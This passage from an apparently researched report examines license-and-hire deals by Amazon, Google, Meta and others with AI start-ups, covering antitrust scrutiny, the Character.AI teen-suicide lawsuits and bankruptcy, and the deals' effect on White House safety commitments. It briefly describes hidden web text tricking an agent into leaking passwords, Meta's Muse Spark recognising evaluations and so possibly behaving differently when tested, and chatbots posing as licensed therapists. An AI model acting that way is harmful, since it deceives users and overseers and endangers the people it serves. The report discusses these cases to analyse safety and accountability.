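The inquiry has no known outcome. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) described the inquiry when they wrote to both agencies again in February 2026, but they did not say how it had ended. They were urging the agencies to block or reverse such deals, so they had good reason to mention any action against Amazon. The FTC may have dropped the matter quietly.

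### Covariant and the whistleblower

Covariant makes AI models for warehouse robots. Amazon announced that it was hiring three founders, Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, along with about a quarter of the staff, and taking a non-exclusive license to Covariant's models. The new hires joined Amazon's warehouse robotics team. Covariant kept its other employees and its dozens of customers, so it lost a much smaller share of its people than Inflection or Adept. Ted Stinson, previously the chief operating officer, took over from Chen.

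GeekWire's *Amazon hires Covariant founders, inks licensing deal with robotics AI startup* notes that the news came out late on a Friday before a holiday weekend, and likens the deal to Amazon's with Adept. A whistleblower later complained to federal regulators that the Covariant deal was an acquisition in disguise. According to AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Inside AI #4*, which summarizes a Washington Post report, the complaint put the price at $380 million and included a recording in which Covariant's chief executive said Amazon had chosen this structure because with a direct acquisition it "would have had a transaction blocked".

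If the recording is genuine, the remark matters because of a federal rule that Warren and colleagues cite in their letter. Under that rule, the authorities disregard any device companies use to avoid their duties under the merger-notification law, and judge the deal by its substance. A company's purpose is usually hard to prove, and here an executive appears to have stated it. But he may only have been guessing at Amazon's reasons, and he was speaking for the company that received the money rather than the one that designed the deal.

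The complaint also alleges that the deal documents restricted Covariant's ability to sell licenses to anyone else, making it a "zombie" company. If so, Amazon's non-exclusive license was close to exclusive in practice. Citing the Post's reporting, Fabbri writes in *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon’s AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws* that the price was more than three times the $119.5 million at which companies typically have to report a deal before closing. She adds that the FTC confirmed it was reviewing the complaint and that Amazon defends the structure as legal.

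| | Inflection | Adept | Covariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving company | Microsoft | Amazon | Amazon |
| Share of staff hired | Almost all | About two-thirds | About a quarter |
| Reported payment | About $650 million | About $25 million, plus roughly $414 million for investors | $380 million, according to the complaint |
| Licensed technology | Intellectual property for chatbots and foundation models | Agent technology, multimodal models and datasets | Robotics models |
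| White House signatories | Both companies | Amazon only | Amazon only |

### Whether the start-ups had promises to lose

Neither Adept nor Covariant is among the 16 White House signatories that Wang and colleagues scored. Neither is on METR's December 2025 list of companies that had published a safety framework or agreed in Seoul to do so. So neither company was left with a promise to a government, as Inflection was, after the people who made it went to work elsewhere.

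Either start-up could still have made promises to its own customers, for instance about how it tested its agents or robots, and those promises would have stayed with the remaining company, as Inflection's October 2023 policy did. Luan writes on his website that he tries to spend as much time as possible with ethics, safety and policy researchers, but a founder's interest in safety doesn't commit his company to anything.

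Amazon's commitments also did not cover Adept's own copies of its models, which Adept planned to keep using in the products it sold. After June 2024, a business could still buy an agent from Adept, which had made no White House commitments, while Amazon, which had made them, could build on the same models. The deal changed even less for Adept's open-source models, since anyone could already download them and the White House pledge on protecting weights covers only unreleased ones.

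If Amazon did limit Covariant's right to license its models, it made the market less competitive, but it also kept more of the technology with Amazon, the only one of the two companies that had made safety commitments.

### Nova Act and Amazon's commitments

In December 2024 Amazon opened an AGI lab in San Francisco led by Luan. According to TechCrunch, former Adept employees formed its core, and Amazon planned to hire a few dozen more researchers from fields such as physics and quantitative finance. Abbeel, formerly of Covariant, was to work closely with the lab. He and Luan wrote that they wanted agents to perform real-world actions, learn from human feedback, correct their own course and infer what people want.

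The laboratory's main product was Nova Act, an AI model and set of developer tools that Amazon unveiled in March 2025. Developers use it to build agents that can fill in forms, test software, extract data and make bookings in a web browser. Luan named Hertz, the password manager 1Password and Amazon's shopping site as customers, according to Mint's *Who is David Luan*.

Amazon's White House commitments certainly applied to some of this work, because the pledge to share information about risks has no scope limit. Suppose the team discovers that hidden text on a web page can trick an agent into sending a customer's password to a stranger. Adept had made no pledge to the government to share such a finding outside the company. Amazon had pledged to work toward sharing such findings with governments and other companies, and it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, as do its biggest competitors.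 The move therefore extended the coverage of the commitments, but only modestly, because the White House worded the pledge loosely.

The five model-specific White House pledges, including those to red-team models and publish reports on their safety, cover only models beyond the industry frontier, so they probably did not apply to Amazon's Nova Act. Luan was proud that Nova Act led some rankings of agents, such as REALBench, but a model can be excellent at operating a browser and still be weaker than GPT-4 at most other things.

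The scope limit is even stranger for Covariant. The red-teaming pledge mentions the control of physical systems, and RFM-1, the Covariant model that Amazon licensed, controls robots in response to text or image commands. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* points out that Covariant maintained hundreds of robots while Amazon had more than 750,000, many of which work near people. A fault in the model could therefore do far more harm at Amazon. Amazon expected the technology to make its warehouses safer, and it may well have. But nobody would call a warehouse robotics model more powerful overall than GPT-4, so the pledge did not require Amazon to test it, even though it posed one of the listed dangers.

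Amazon also signed the Seoul commitments and has published the document they call for, its Frontier Model Safety Framework. The commitments probably did not oblige Amazon to assess Nova Act, because they concern general-purpose frontier models and a browser agent is a specialized product.

Amazon may have assessed a general model on which Nova Act depends, which would be useful but incomplete. Such assessments typically test whether a model has enough knowledge to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. An agent also needs to be tested for what it might do while logged in to a customer's accounts, including when a website is designed to deceive it. Outsiders could not conclude that the Adept team's work had become safer at Amazon without a safety report on Nova Act that covered this, and the wording of Amazon's public commitments probably left it free not to publish one.

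### The founders' departure from Amazon

By GeekWire's count, four of the five Adept co-founders at Amazon have since left, most recently Luan. He announced his exit in February 2026, saying he wanted to "cook up something new" and spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. Mint reports that the others who left had taken different roles across the industry. Prasad, to whom Luan had reported, left before him, and Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) called that departure somewhat of a surprise. Peter DeSantis, an Amazon executive of 27 years, took over Luan's team.

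Amazon then closed the San Francisco team in July 2026 during wider layoffs in its AGI division, according to the published summary of a conference talk (Khandelwal, 2026, in *Agents, codebases, and teams*). Amazon kept selling Nova Act through its cloud service.

Amazon thus lost many of the people who had built its agent, much as Inflection had lost the people who built Pi. But Amazon still sold the product and had thousands of other engineers, along with the money to assign some of them to testing and monitoring Nova Act, so it could still keep its commitments. The founders, however, took with them any unwritten knowledge of the agent's weaknesses, and the White House text did not require Amazon to make sure they recorded it.

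## Character.AI and Google

In August 2024 Google made a license-and-hire deal with Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or figures users invent. Less than three months later, the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died sued both companies. A federal court had to consider whether Google could be liable for a chatbot that another company owned and ran.

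### The August 2024 deal

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model, before they founded Character.AI in November 2021. On 2 August 2024, Character.AI announced that they were returning to Google. Cai (2024) reported in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* that Google had also obtained a non-exclusive license to the startup's language model technology, and that the deal resembled earlier ones by Microsoft and Amazon.

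Only some of the researchers left with the founders. Most of the staff stayed, and general counsel Dominic Perella became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. Character.AI kept its app and users. It planned to focus less on training its own models and more on post-training, which adapts an existing model to a particular use, according to Neowin's *Character.AI's founders to rejoin Google but chatbot firm will also get funding*. It could also build on other companies' models.

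Character.AI was better able than Inflection to keep its product safe. Microsoft had hired nearly everyone who ran Pi, but Google left most of Character.AI's employees at the company, where they could presumably still change the app's safety rules.

Character.AI did not disclose how much it received. The usual figure is $2.7 billion, about four times what Microsoft reportedly paid in the Inflection deal. Character.AI's investors sold their shares in the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024), whereas Inflection's investors kept theirs. Google also gave up a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. The license was non-exclusive, but in April 2025 the defendants told the court that Google was the only licensee.

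Character.AI never signed the White House commitments, so it had no pledge to the government to keep after its founders left for Google. Google had made the commitments in July 2023, and the founders worked there under those commitments and the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main family of models, according to Futurism. By October 2026 he had moved to OpenAI, as Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

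### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became deeply attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, spent more time alone and did worse at school. He also talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024, moments after his last conversation on the app, according to The Verge Today's *Character ai google wrongful death lawsuit* (2024).

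Garcia sued in Florida that October. She alleged that the company had released the app without adequate protection for children, and that it neither alerted her nor offered help when her son mentioned suicide. The defendants were Character Technologies (the company's legal name), its two founders, Google, and Google's parent, Alphabet. Garcia later dropped Alphabet from the case. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices, according to Tech Policy Press.

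The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarizes her case against Google, which starts with events well before the license. By her account, the founders wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words. The founders began work on their own startup while still at Google, then left. From May 2023, Google supplied the startup with cloud computing, including specialized chips, and received the convertible note in exchange.

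Garcia alleged that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, then returned to Google through a deal that left "a shell of a company". Her lawyers quoted Shazeer as saying that large companies had "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026), Google maintained that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing its model.

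### The theories of liability

In May 2025 the court ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could plausibly make the defendant liable. The ruling therefore didn't establish that Google had done anything Garcia alleged.

Garcia first argued that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes harm. It can also be liable if it plays a substantial role in building the component into the final product and doing so makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google". The court said this would not be enough if she meant only that the startup had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But she also alleged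 that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The court accepted that this could make Google a component supplier. The alleged defect was the chatbots' humanlike behavior.

The cloud service is the weaker half of this argument, because many companies rent out chips without helping to design what their customers build. At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that Google had done more.

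Her second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires a wrong by someone else, actual knowledge of it, and substantial help in committing it. The court thought Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could show that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. On substantial help, the court distinguished the case from *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a Supreme Court case about ISIS's use of services open to everyone. Google's cloud services were available only to sophisticated customers, and Google had allegedly tailored them to Character.AI's needs.

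The court held only that the inference about knowledge was plausible, and it would have been difficult to prove. A Google researcher could know that people read too much into LaMDA's answers without knowing that another company's app was harming teenagers.

Of the claims against Google, unjust enrichment involved the license most directly. In Florida, a plaintiff must show that she conferred a benefit directly on the defendant. Garcia argued that Google had benefited from access to models trained on users' conversations, but the court found this too indirect. It let the claim continue because she also alleged that Google had received the user data itself, including her son's, though it noted that the evidence might show otherwise.

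The claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices also survived. On the negligence claim, the court reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. It treated the defendants as a group and did not explain how Google, which had not released the app, controlled the risk. The court dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at the son rather than the mother.

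Two defenses could have ended much of the case for every defendant. The first was that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech, but the court was "not prepared" to hold this at that stage. The second was that Character.AI was a service and so not subject to product liability. The court ruled that the app was a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

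Google strongly disagreed with the ruling, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable as a component maker.

### Conduct before and after the deal

Setzer died five months before Google obtained the license and rehired the founders, so Garcia had to rely mainly on what Google had done earlier.

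| Google's alleged conduct | When | How the court treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the technology and studying its dangers | By November 2021 | Supported the component and aiding claims |
| Supplying tailored cloud computing | From May 2023 | Supported the same two claims |
| Licensing models trained on users' conversations | August 2024 | Too indirect a benefit for unjust enrichment |
| Rehiring the founders and leaving "a shell" | August 2024 | Relevant to whether the founders could be sued in Florida |
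| Receiving user data | No date in the order | Enough for unjust enrichment to continue |

The court considered the shell company allegation only in deciding whether it had jurisdiction over the founders. Garcia argued that they and their company were so closely linked that a Florida court with jurisdiction over the company also had jurisdiction over them. The court did not find that the company was a shell, but it let her look for evidence of the link and allowed the founders to object again after 90 days.

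*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, fairly describes Character.AI as a startup that came out of Google and then partly returned. But the allegations supporting the claim that Google was a component supplier would have been the same if the founders had never gone back. The license could not have made Google a supplier, because it gave Character.AI's technology to Google.

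If a child had instead first used the app in 2025 and come to harm, the founders, who knew how the chatbots worked, would by then have been Google employees. The family could have argued that Google now had the founders' knowledge, but would still have needed to show that Google was helping to run the app or supplying part of it. The May 2025 ruling didn't address this situation.

### The settlements

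Other families sued both companies. Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC* covers a Texas case from December 2024, and Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports three more from September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in those three states, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). The agreement in Garcia's case included Google and both founders. The Florida filing called it a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", as The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026) reports. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according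 to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The settlements ended the families' claims without establishing whether the chatbots caused Setzer's death, whether Google supplied a defective component, or whether Google knew about the danger. A company may settle a weak claim to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, or a strong one because it expects to lose. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell how Google and Character.AI divided any payment, which might have indicated how much responsibility each was willing to accept.

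The settlements also set no legal precedent. Other judges can still consult the May 2025 order, but it does not bind them because it came from a trial court, and it decided only that Garcia had alleged enough for her case to continue.

### Harm rather than a broken pledge

None of Garcia's claims against Google depended on the White House commitments, even though Google made them while Setzer was using the app. The commitments would probably have been of little use to her, because Google made them for its own models and their language on protecting children is very general. The deceptive-practices claim came closest to alleging a broken promise, but it concerned chatbots that claimed to be real people or mental health professionals, not a company's statements about its safety testing. Whether deception law or successor liability could apply to a pledge like Inflection's is a separate question.

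A lawsuit against Microsoft on the same theories would need someone whom Pi had harmed. A missing safety paper or an unopened bug bounty would not be enough. The plaintiff would also have to show that Microsoft contributed to the harm. As with Google, the license would be poor evidence of this, because the technology went from Inflection to Microsoft. Microsoft's temporary engineering support after the deal would be more relevant, but only if it involved the part of Pi that caused the harm.

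### New rules for minors

Until August 2024, Character.AI's app had an age rating of 12 and over, according to Garcia's complaint. After she sued, the company introduced safety measures, including a notice reminding users that they were not talking to a real person. In 2025 it announced age-checking systems and a one-hour daily limit for young users, according to Cotidianul's *Character.AI intenționează să scoată la licitație datele și conversațiile*.

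The biggest change came in November 2025, when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 and added an age-checking tool, as HWSW's *Megállapodott a Character.AI a pereskedő családokkal* reports. The company acknowledged questions about "how teens do, and should, interact with this new technology".

By then Character.AI was under pressure. In April 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media and a Stanford mental health lab had recommended keeping companion chatbots away from minors. Texas investigated the company over what the state's attorney general called misleading mental health claims, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. California passed new chatbot safety laws that year. On 16 September Garcia testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee about the dangers of chatbots for children (Garcia, 2025), the same week that families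 filed the Colorado and New York lawsuits.

Character.AI did not attribute the ban to any one of these, but the timing suggests that lawsuits and public criticism mattered more than any earlier safety promise. The ban affected a substantial part of its audience. Cotidianul, citing a court filing by state attorneys general, reports that the app had more than 21.6 million US users in March 2025, of whom over 2.1 million were registered as minors.

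There is no sign that Google had a say in these changes. The remaining company made them under its new managers, who still had a product team to carry them out. The ban did not end the company's legal problems. Kentucky sued in January 2026, alleging that the chatbots led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

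### Disney and the bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company blamed high costs, possible liability from lawsuits, and regulators' attention, according to court documents quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

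Disney had already hired most of the staff left at Character.AI after the Google deal, which made Character.AI the remaining company in a second license-and-hire deal. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that 66 of the company's 86 employees, including its former chief executive, had moved to Disney, which expected to pay them $180 million over three years. Disney offered much less, $20 million, for a non-exclusive license to the company's technology.

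According to *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026), a draft court order addressed liability directly this time, leaving existing obligations and lawsuits with Character.AI and specifying that the Disney deal was not a merger. The license covered systems for moderating content and estimating users' ages, so Disney would get the tools Character.AI used to protect minors without taking on the legal claims over harm to minors.

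Character.AI still needed the employees Disney had hired from it. Disney agreed to provide transition services through them, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). This arrangement resembles Microsoft's support for Inflection, and it could matter in a future lawsuit if those employees worked on a feature that harmed someone.

State attorneys general opposed the sale, arguing that Disney had secured it before the bankruptcy began (Archer, 2026, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*). The judge allowed the sale process to continue but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. According to Realtid, the court could consider the releases separately later.

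The app is going to a different buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave, as the winning bidder for the platform, brand and AI models. Its bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18.

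Character.AI proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people with claims against the old company may have to seek payment from the sale proceeds and its remaining assets, alongside its other creditors. Neither sale was final on 3 December, when the attorneys general asked for a week's delay to the hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, according to Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026).

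Smirks and Pangs has said it will maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards". The announcement does not mention the ban on open-ended chat for minors. Even if existing under-18 accounts were left out, the new owner could admit minors again unless the court, a regulator or another law prevented it.

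## Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI is the closest match to Inflection among the companies that made the White House commitments. It signed in September 2023. Meta, which had signed in July 2023, hired Scale AI's chief executive and some of its staff in June 2025. Adept, Covariant and Character.AI had not made the commitments before their deals.

Scale's main business is preparing the data that other companies use to train AI models, and it also tests models. Alexandr Wang, one of its founders, ran it until the deal. (He is not the Wang of Wang and colleagues, whose first author is Jennifer Wang.)

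### The June 2025 deal

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Alexandr Wang for a new team working on "superintelligence", as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Meta had been a customer since 2019 and already owned some shares. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reports that Scale planned to distribute part of the money to shareholders and holders of vested equity, and likens the terms to those of the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals.

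Far fewer people moved than in the Inflection deal. Scale had roughly 1,500 employees, and Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) expected only a small number to join Meta. But some came from the team that mattered most for safety, Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL). Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Meta took "the best people" from the lab, and they regard the investment as little more than a way to hire those people and their boss. "Best" is Kan and colleagues' own judgment, and it is unclear how many people left the lab.

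Everything else remained with Scale AI, including its contracts, data business and White House commitments. Jason Droege, its chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, became interim chief executive.

### A stake instead of a license

Meta's deal with Scale AI appears not to have included a license. A stake gives the buyer a share of the company's value but, unlike a license, no right to use its technology.

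Suppose Birch, the large company in the earlier example, had bought 49% of Alder instead of licensing its models. Birch couldn't have used the models. If Alder were sold for $1 billion, Birch would receive about $490 million, and if Alder failed, Birch would lose its investment. With the license, Birch could use the models from the start and would probably still have its copies if Alder failed, but it would gain nothing from a sale. As a shareholder, Meta therefore has a stronger financial reason to keep Scale alive than a license holder would.

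Meta's shares in Scale AI carry no votes, so it can't use them to elect directors. Data Phoenix reports that, for this reason, the deal did not qualify for antitrust review, although regulators could still examine it if they suspected the companies had designed it to avoid review.

Meta has another connection to Scale's board through Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI work and remained a Scale director. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised on Scale's behalf that he would stay out of daily management, like any outside director, and that directors would recuse themselves where necessary to manage conflicts of interest. But by July 2026 he was chairman, according to Scale AI (2026), which announced that the board had appointed a new chief executive, Francis deSouza. Wang has a legal duty to act in Scale's interest,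 and recusal can keep him out of a discussion of one competitor's contract. Recusal is less useful for decisions that affect every customer, such as who should run the company.

### Independence and lost customers

Scale quickly distinguished its deal from the others. Lennon and Levinson wrote that "unlike other recent deals in the AI space", Scale was not combining its operations with Meta's. They said that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or other customers' confidential data, and that Scale kept each customer's data separate. Two weeks later, Droege said that Meta had no "preferential access" to anything, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

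Scale's largest customers had reason to worry even if all of this was true. An AI developer that hires Scale may have to hand over outputs from unreleased models, safety data, evaluation scoring rules and product plans, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. Lennon and Levinson pointed to outside security tests and certifications. These can show that Scale protects its data well, but they don't show what a director learns at a board meeting.

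A person close to the deal told Platformer that Scale expected Google DeepMind and OpenAI to leave. Sacra reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back. That is about 13% of Scale's annual revenue at the end of 2024, which Sacra estimates at $1.5 billion.

Scale has since relied more on business and government customers. DeSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became chief executive in August 2026. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, sees his appointment as a shift toward selling AI to large companies. New customers include BP and the Mayo Clinic. Paul Vogel, formerly of Spotify, will become chief financial officer in January 2027. Estrada (2026), in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*, gives $29 billion as the latest confirmed valuation, so no later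 investor has publicly confirmed or revised the price Meta paid.

Scale's data business is harder to assess. Scale claims that its data supports model development at "many of the major frontier labs", but Meta is the only such lab on Estrada's short list of customers. Kan and colleagues name Mercor, Surge and Handshake as the three established companies in the market for human-made training data, each with over $1 billion in annual revenue, and leave Scale out.

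### What the commitments asked of a data company

The September 2023 text, which Scale signed, applies its five model-specific pledges to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. But Scale "doesn't make AI models", as Fortune (2025) put it, so these pledges had little to apply to. Scale claimed experience in fine-tuning models, and the text doesn't specify whether a model that Scale adapts for a customer counts as Scale's own. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that some pledges, such as the one on protecting model weights, made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models.

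Scale interpreted its role differently. In *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published the day it signed, Scale AI promised to help the wider AI community understand the technology's risks and to work with leading developers to evaluate the safety of their models. It did not go through the eight pledges. The company called red-teaming a "core pillar" of its approach and noted that the White House had announced its selection to develop the platform for a large red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

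Scale was mainly offering to help other signatories keep their promises. This was probably the most useful thing it could do, but the White House text did not require it. It also depended on other developers letting Scale see their unreleased models. If Google and OpenAI withdrew safety testing along with their data work, the Meta deal reduced Scale's ability to help, without breaching any pledge.

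The commitments didn't protect those developers' secrets either. The third pledge covers unreleased model weights, but Scale mostly handled training data, model outputs and test materials. To protect these, its customers had to rely on their contracts and Scale's assurances.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, Scale scored 36.7%, the same as Inflection. The evidence ends in December 2024, almost six months before the Meta deal, so the score doesn't measure the deal's effect. The score is also less impressive than it looks, because seven of Scale's 11 points are ones that at least 14 of the 16 signatories earned: four for watermarking and one each for joining a forum, describing a model's capabilities and listing inappropriate uses. Scale scored zero for protecting model weights, which is unsurprising because it has few or no models of its own.

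There is no sign that Scale has discussed its commitments since it signed. Wang and colleagues list eight companies that had publicly discussed their conduct under the pledges, including Inflection but not Scale. Neither Lennon and Levinson's post about the Meta deal nor the announcement of deSouza's appointment mentions the commitments. Scale did not join the Seoul commitments, so it never had to publish a safety framework.

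Some of Scale's testing work has continued. Meta tested its Muse Spark model with PropensityBench, which researchers from the University of Maryland and Scale developed, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Meta therefore used a safety test developed partly by a company it half owns. Meta's own scientists ran the test and the university led the project, so this is less of a concern than if Scale had run the test and reported the results privately.

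Scale also continues to work for governments. *The Anatomy of AI Deployment* (Mohamed, November 2026) describes Scale's method for helping public agencies build AI systems, based on dozens of deployments. This work differs from testing powerful new models for dangerous capabilities, and it isn't clear whether Scale still does such testing for governments or for any major developer other than Meta.

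### Meta's framework and the Muse models

McKay reports in *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’ with Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang* that within weeks of the deal, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put all the company's AI teams into a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs and made Alexandr Wang chief AI officer. The people who came from Scale now worked under Meta's White House and Seoul commitments and the safety framework it had published in February 2025.

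Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* describes the two main thresholds in that first framework. If a model posed a high risk, for instance by helping with a biological attack, Meta would restrict it internally until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. If the risk was critical, Meta would stop development. Version 1.1 covered future models that Meta expected to match or exceed the most advanced ones, the same scope as the Seoul commitments.

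Meta revised the framework in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark, the first large model from Alexandr Wang's group. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta also promised "Safety & Preparedness Reports" that would give its test results, its reasons for releasing each model and the problems it had not yet solved. By October it was calling the document the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, but it did not say in its launch announcement whether anything else had changed.

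The first of these reports was 158 pages long and came out about a week after Muse Spark, according to Williams's *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the model had low rates of deception and was less willing than comparable models to help with cyberattacks. Meta acknowledged that determined attackers could still get past the model's safeguards, and that hidden instructions could mislead the model when it acted as an agent.

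The most worrying result came from outside Meta, when Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, found that Muse Spark recognized evaluations more often than any model it had tested before. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than with real users, so Meta's good results on deception are less reassuring than they seem. Meta also has a poor record of reporting its own results. Williams writes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the company had "fudged" some benchmark scores for Llama 4. That happened before Alexandr Wang arrived, but it is a good reason to give more weight to Apollo's findings than to Meta's.

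Meta also published safety documents for later Muse models. Its report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that runs several agents in parallel, was shorter and covered only the tests most relevant to that design. Its July evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 is over 100 pages long and includes interviews with the model about its training.

Meta released its next models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October 2026 with a model card but without their full report, which Meta promised "soon" in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), the card's main finding was that Meta could not rule out that the models would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or lower.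 The decision to release the models therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked, and outsiders would need the full report to assess that.

Whether the July 2023 wording required these reports again depends on the phrase "current industry frontier". Meta published one for Muse Spark, which the wording covers if the frontier is fixed at 2023, but probably doesn't if the frontier moves. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* notes that Muse Spark ranked behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on an independent index.

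Muse Spark was also Meta's first AI model without open weights. This makes the third White House pledge, on unreleased weights, more important for Meta. Meta had to guard each Llama model's weights only until it published them, but it has to guard Muse Spark's as long as they stay private. Wang and colleagues gave Meta no points for weight security at the end of 2024.

Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, spoke about safety in November 2026. He said he was proud that he and Zuckerberg had delayed Muse for months and that Meta had taken a leading part in that year's White House accord, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Scale did not sign the accord.

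### Scale and Inflection compared

| | Inflection | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lost to the other company | Almost all of about 70 | A small number of about 1,500, including people from its safety lab |
| Ownership after the deal | Earlier investors kept their shares | Meta owns 49% without votes, and its chief AI officer chairs the board |
| Technology transferred | Non-exclusive license, probably including model weights | None reported |
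| Work continued | Pi and business products, with new staff | Data, testing and business applications, with fewer large AI developers as customers |
| Seoul commitments | Signed, but no framework by December 2025 | Not signed |
| Statements on the White House commitments since the deal | None found | None found |

Scale had much less to recover from than Inflection. It kept most of its staff, and its interim chief executive already knew the business. Losing people from SEAL may have hurt its testing work, but a company of that size could hire replacements.

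Scale's silence about its commitments is harder to excuse because its chairman led the company when it signed, whereas Inflection's new managers inherited promises they had not made. Scale could at least have published a page explaining which of the eight pledges it thought applied to a data company and what it had done about them.

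## Windsurf, Google and Cognition

In July 2025, eleven months after the Character.AI deal, Google licensed technology from Windsurf, a startup that makes an AI code editor, and hired its founders. Three days later another startup, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company. Windsurf's customers were therefore dealing with a company that had a new owner and most of its old staff, whereas Inflection had no such buyer after Microsoft's deal.

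### From OpenAI's offer to Cognition's purchase

Windsurf, formerly Codeium, is legally named Exafunction Inc. Its main product is an integrated development environment (IDE), a program in which developers write, run and test code. The IDE includes an agent called Cascade that can carry out programming tasks itself.

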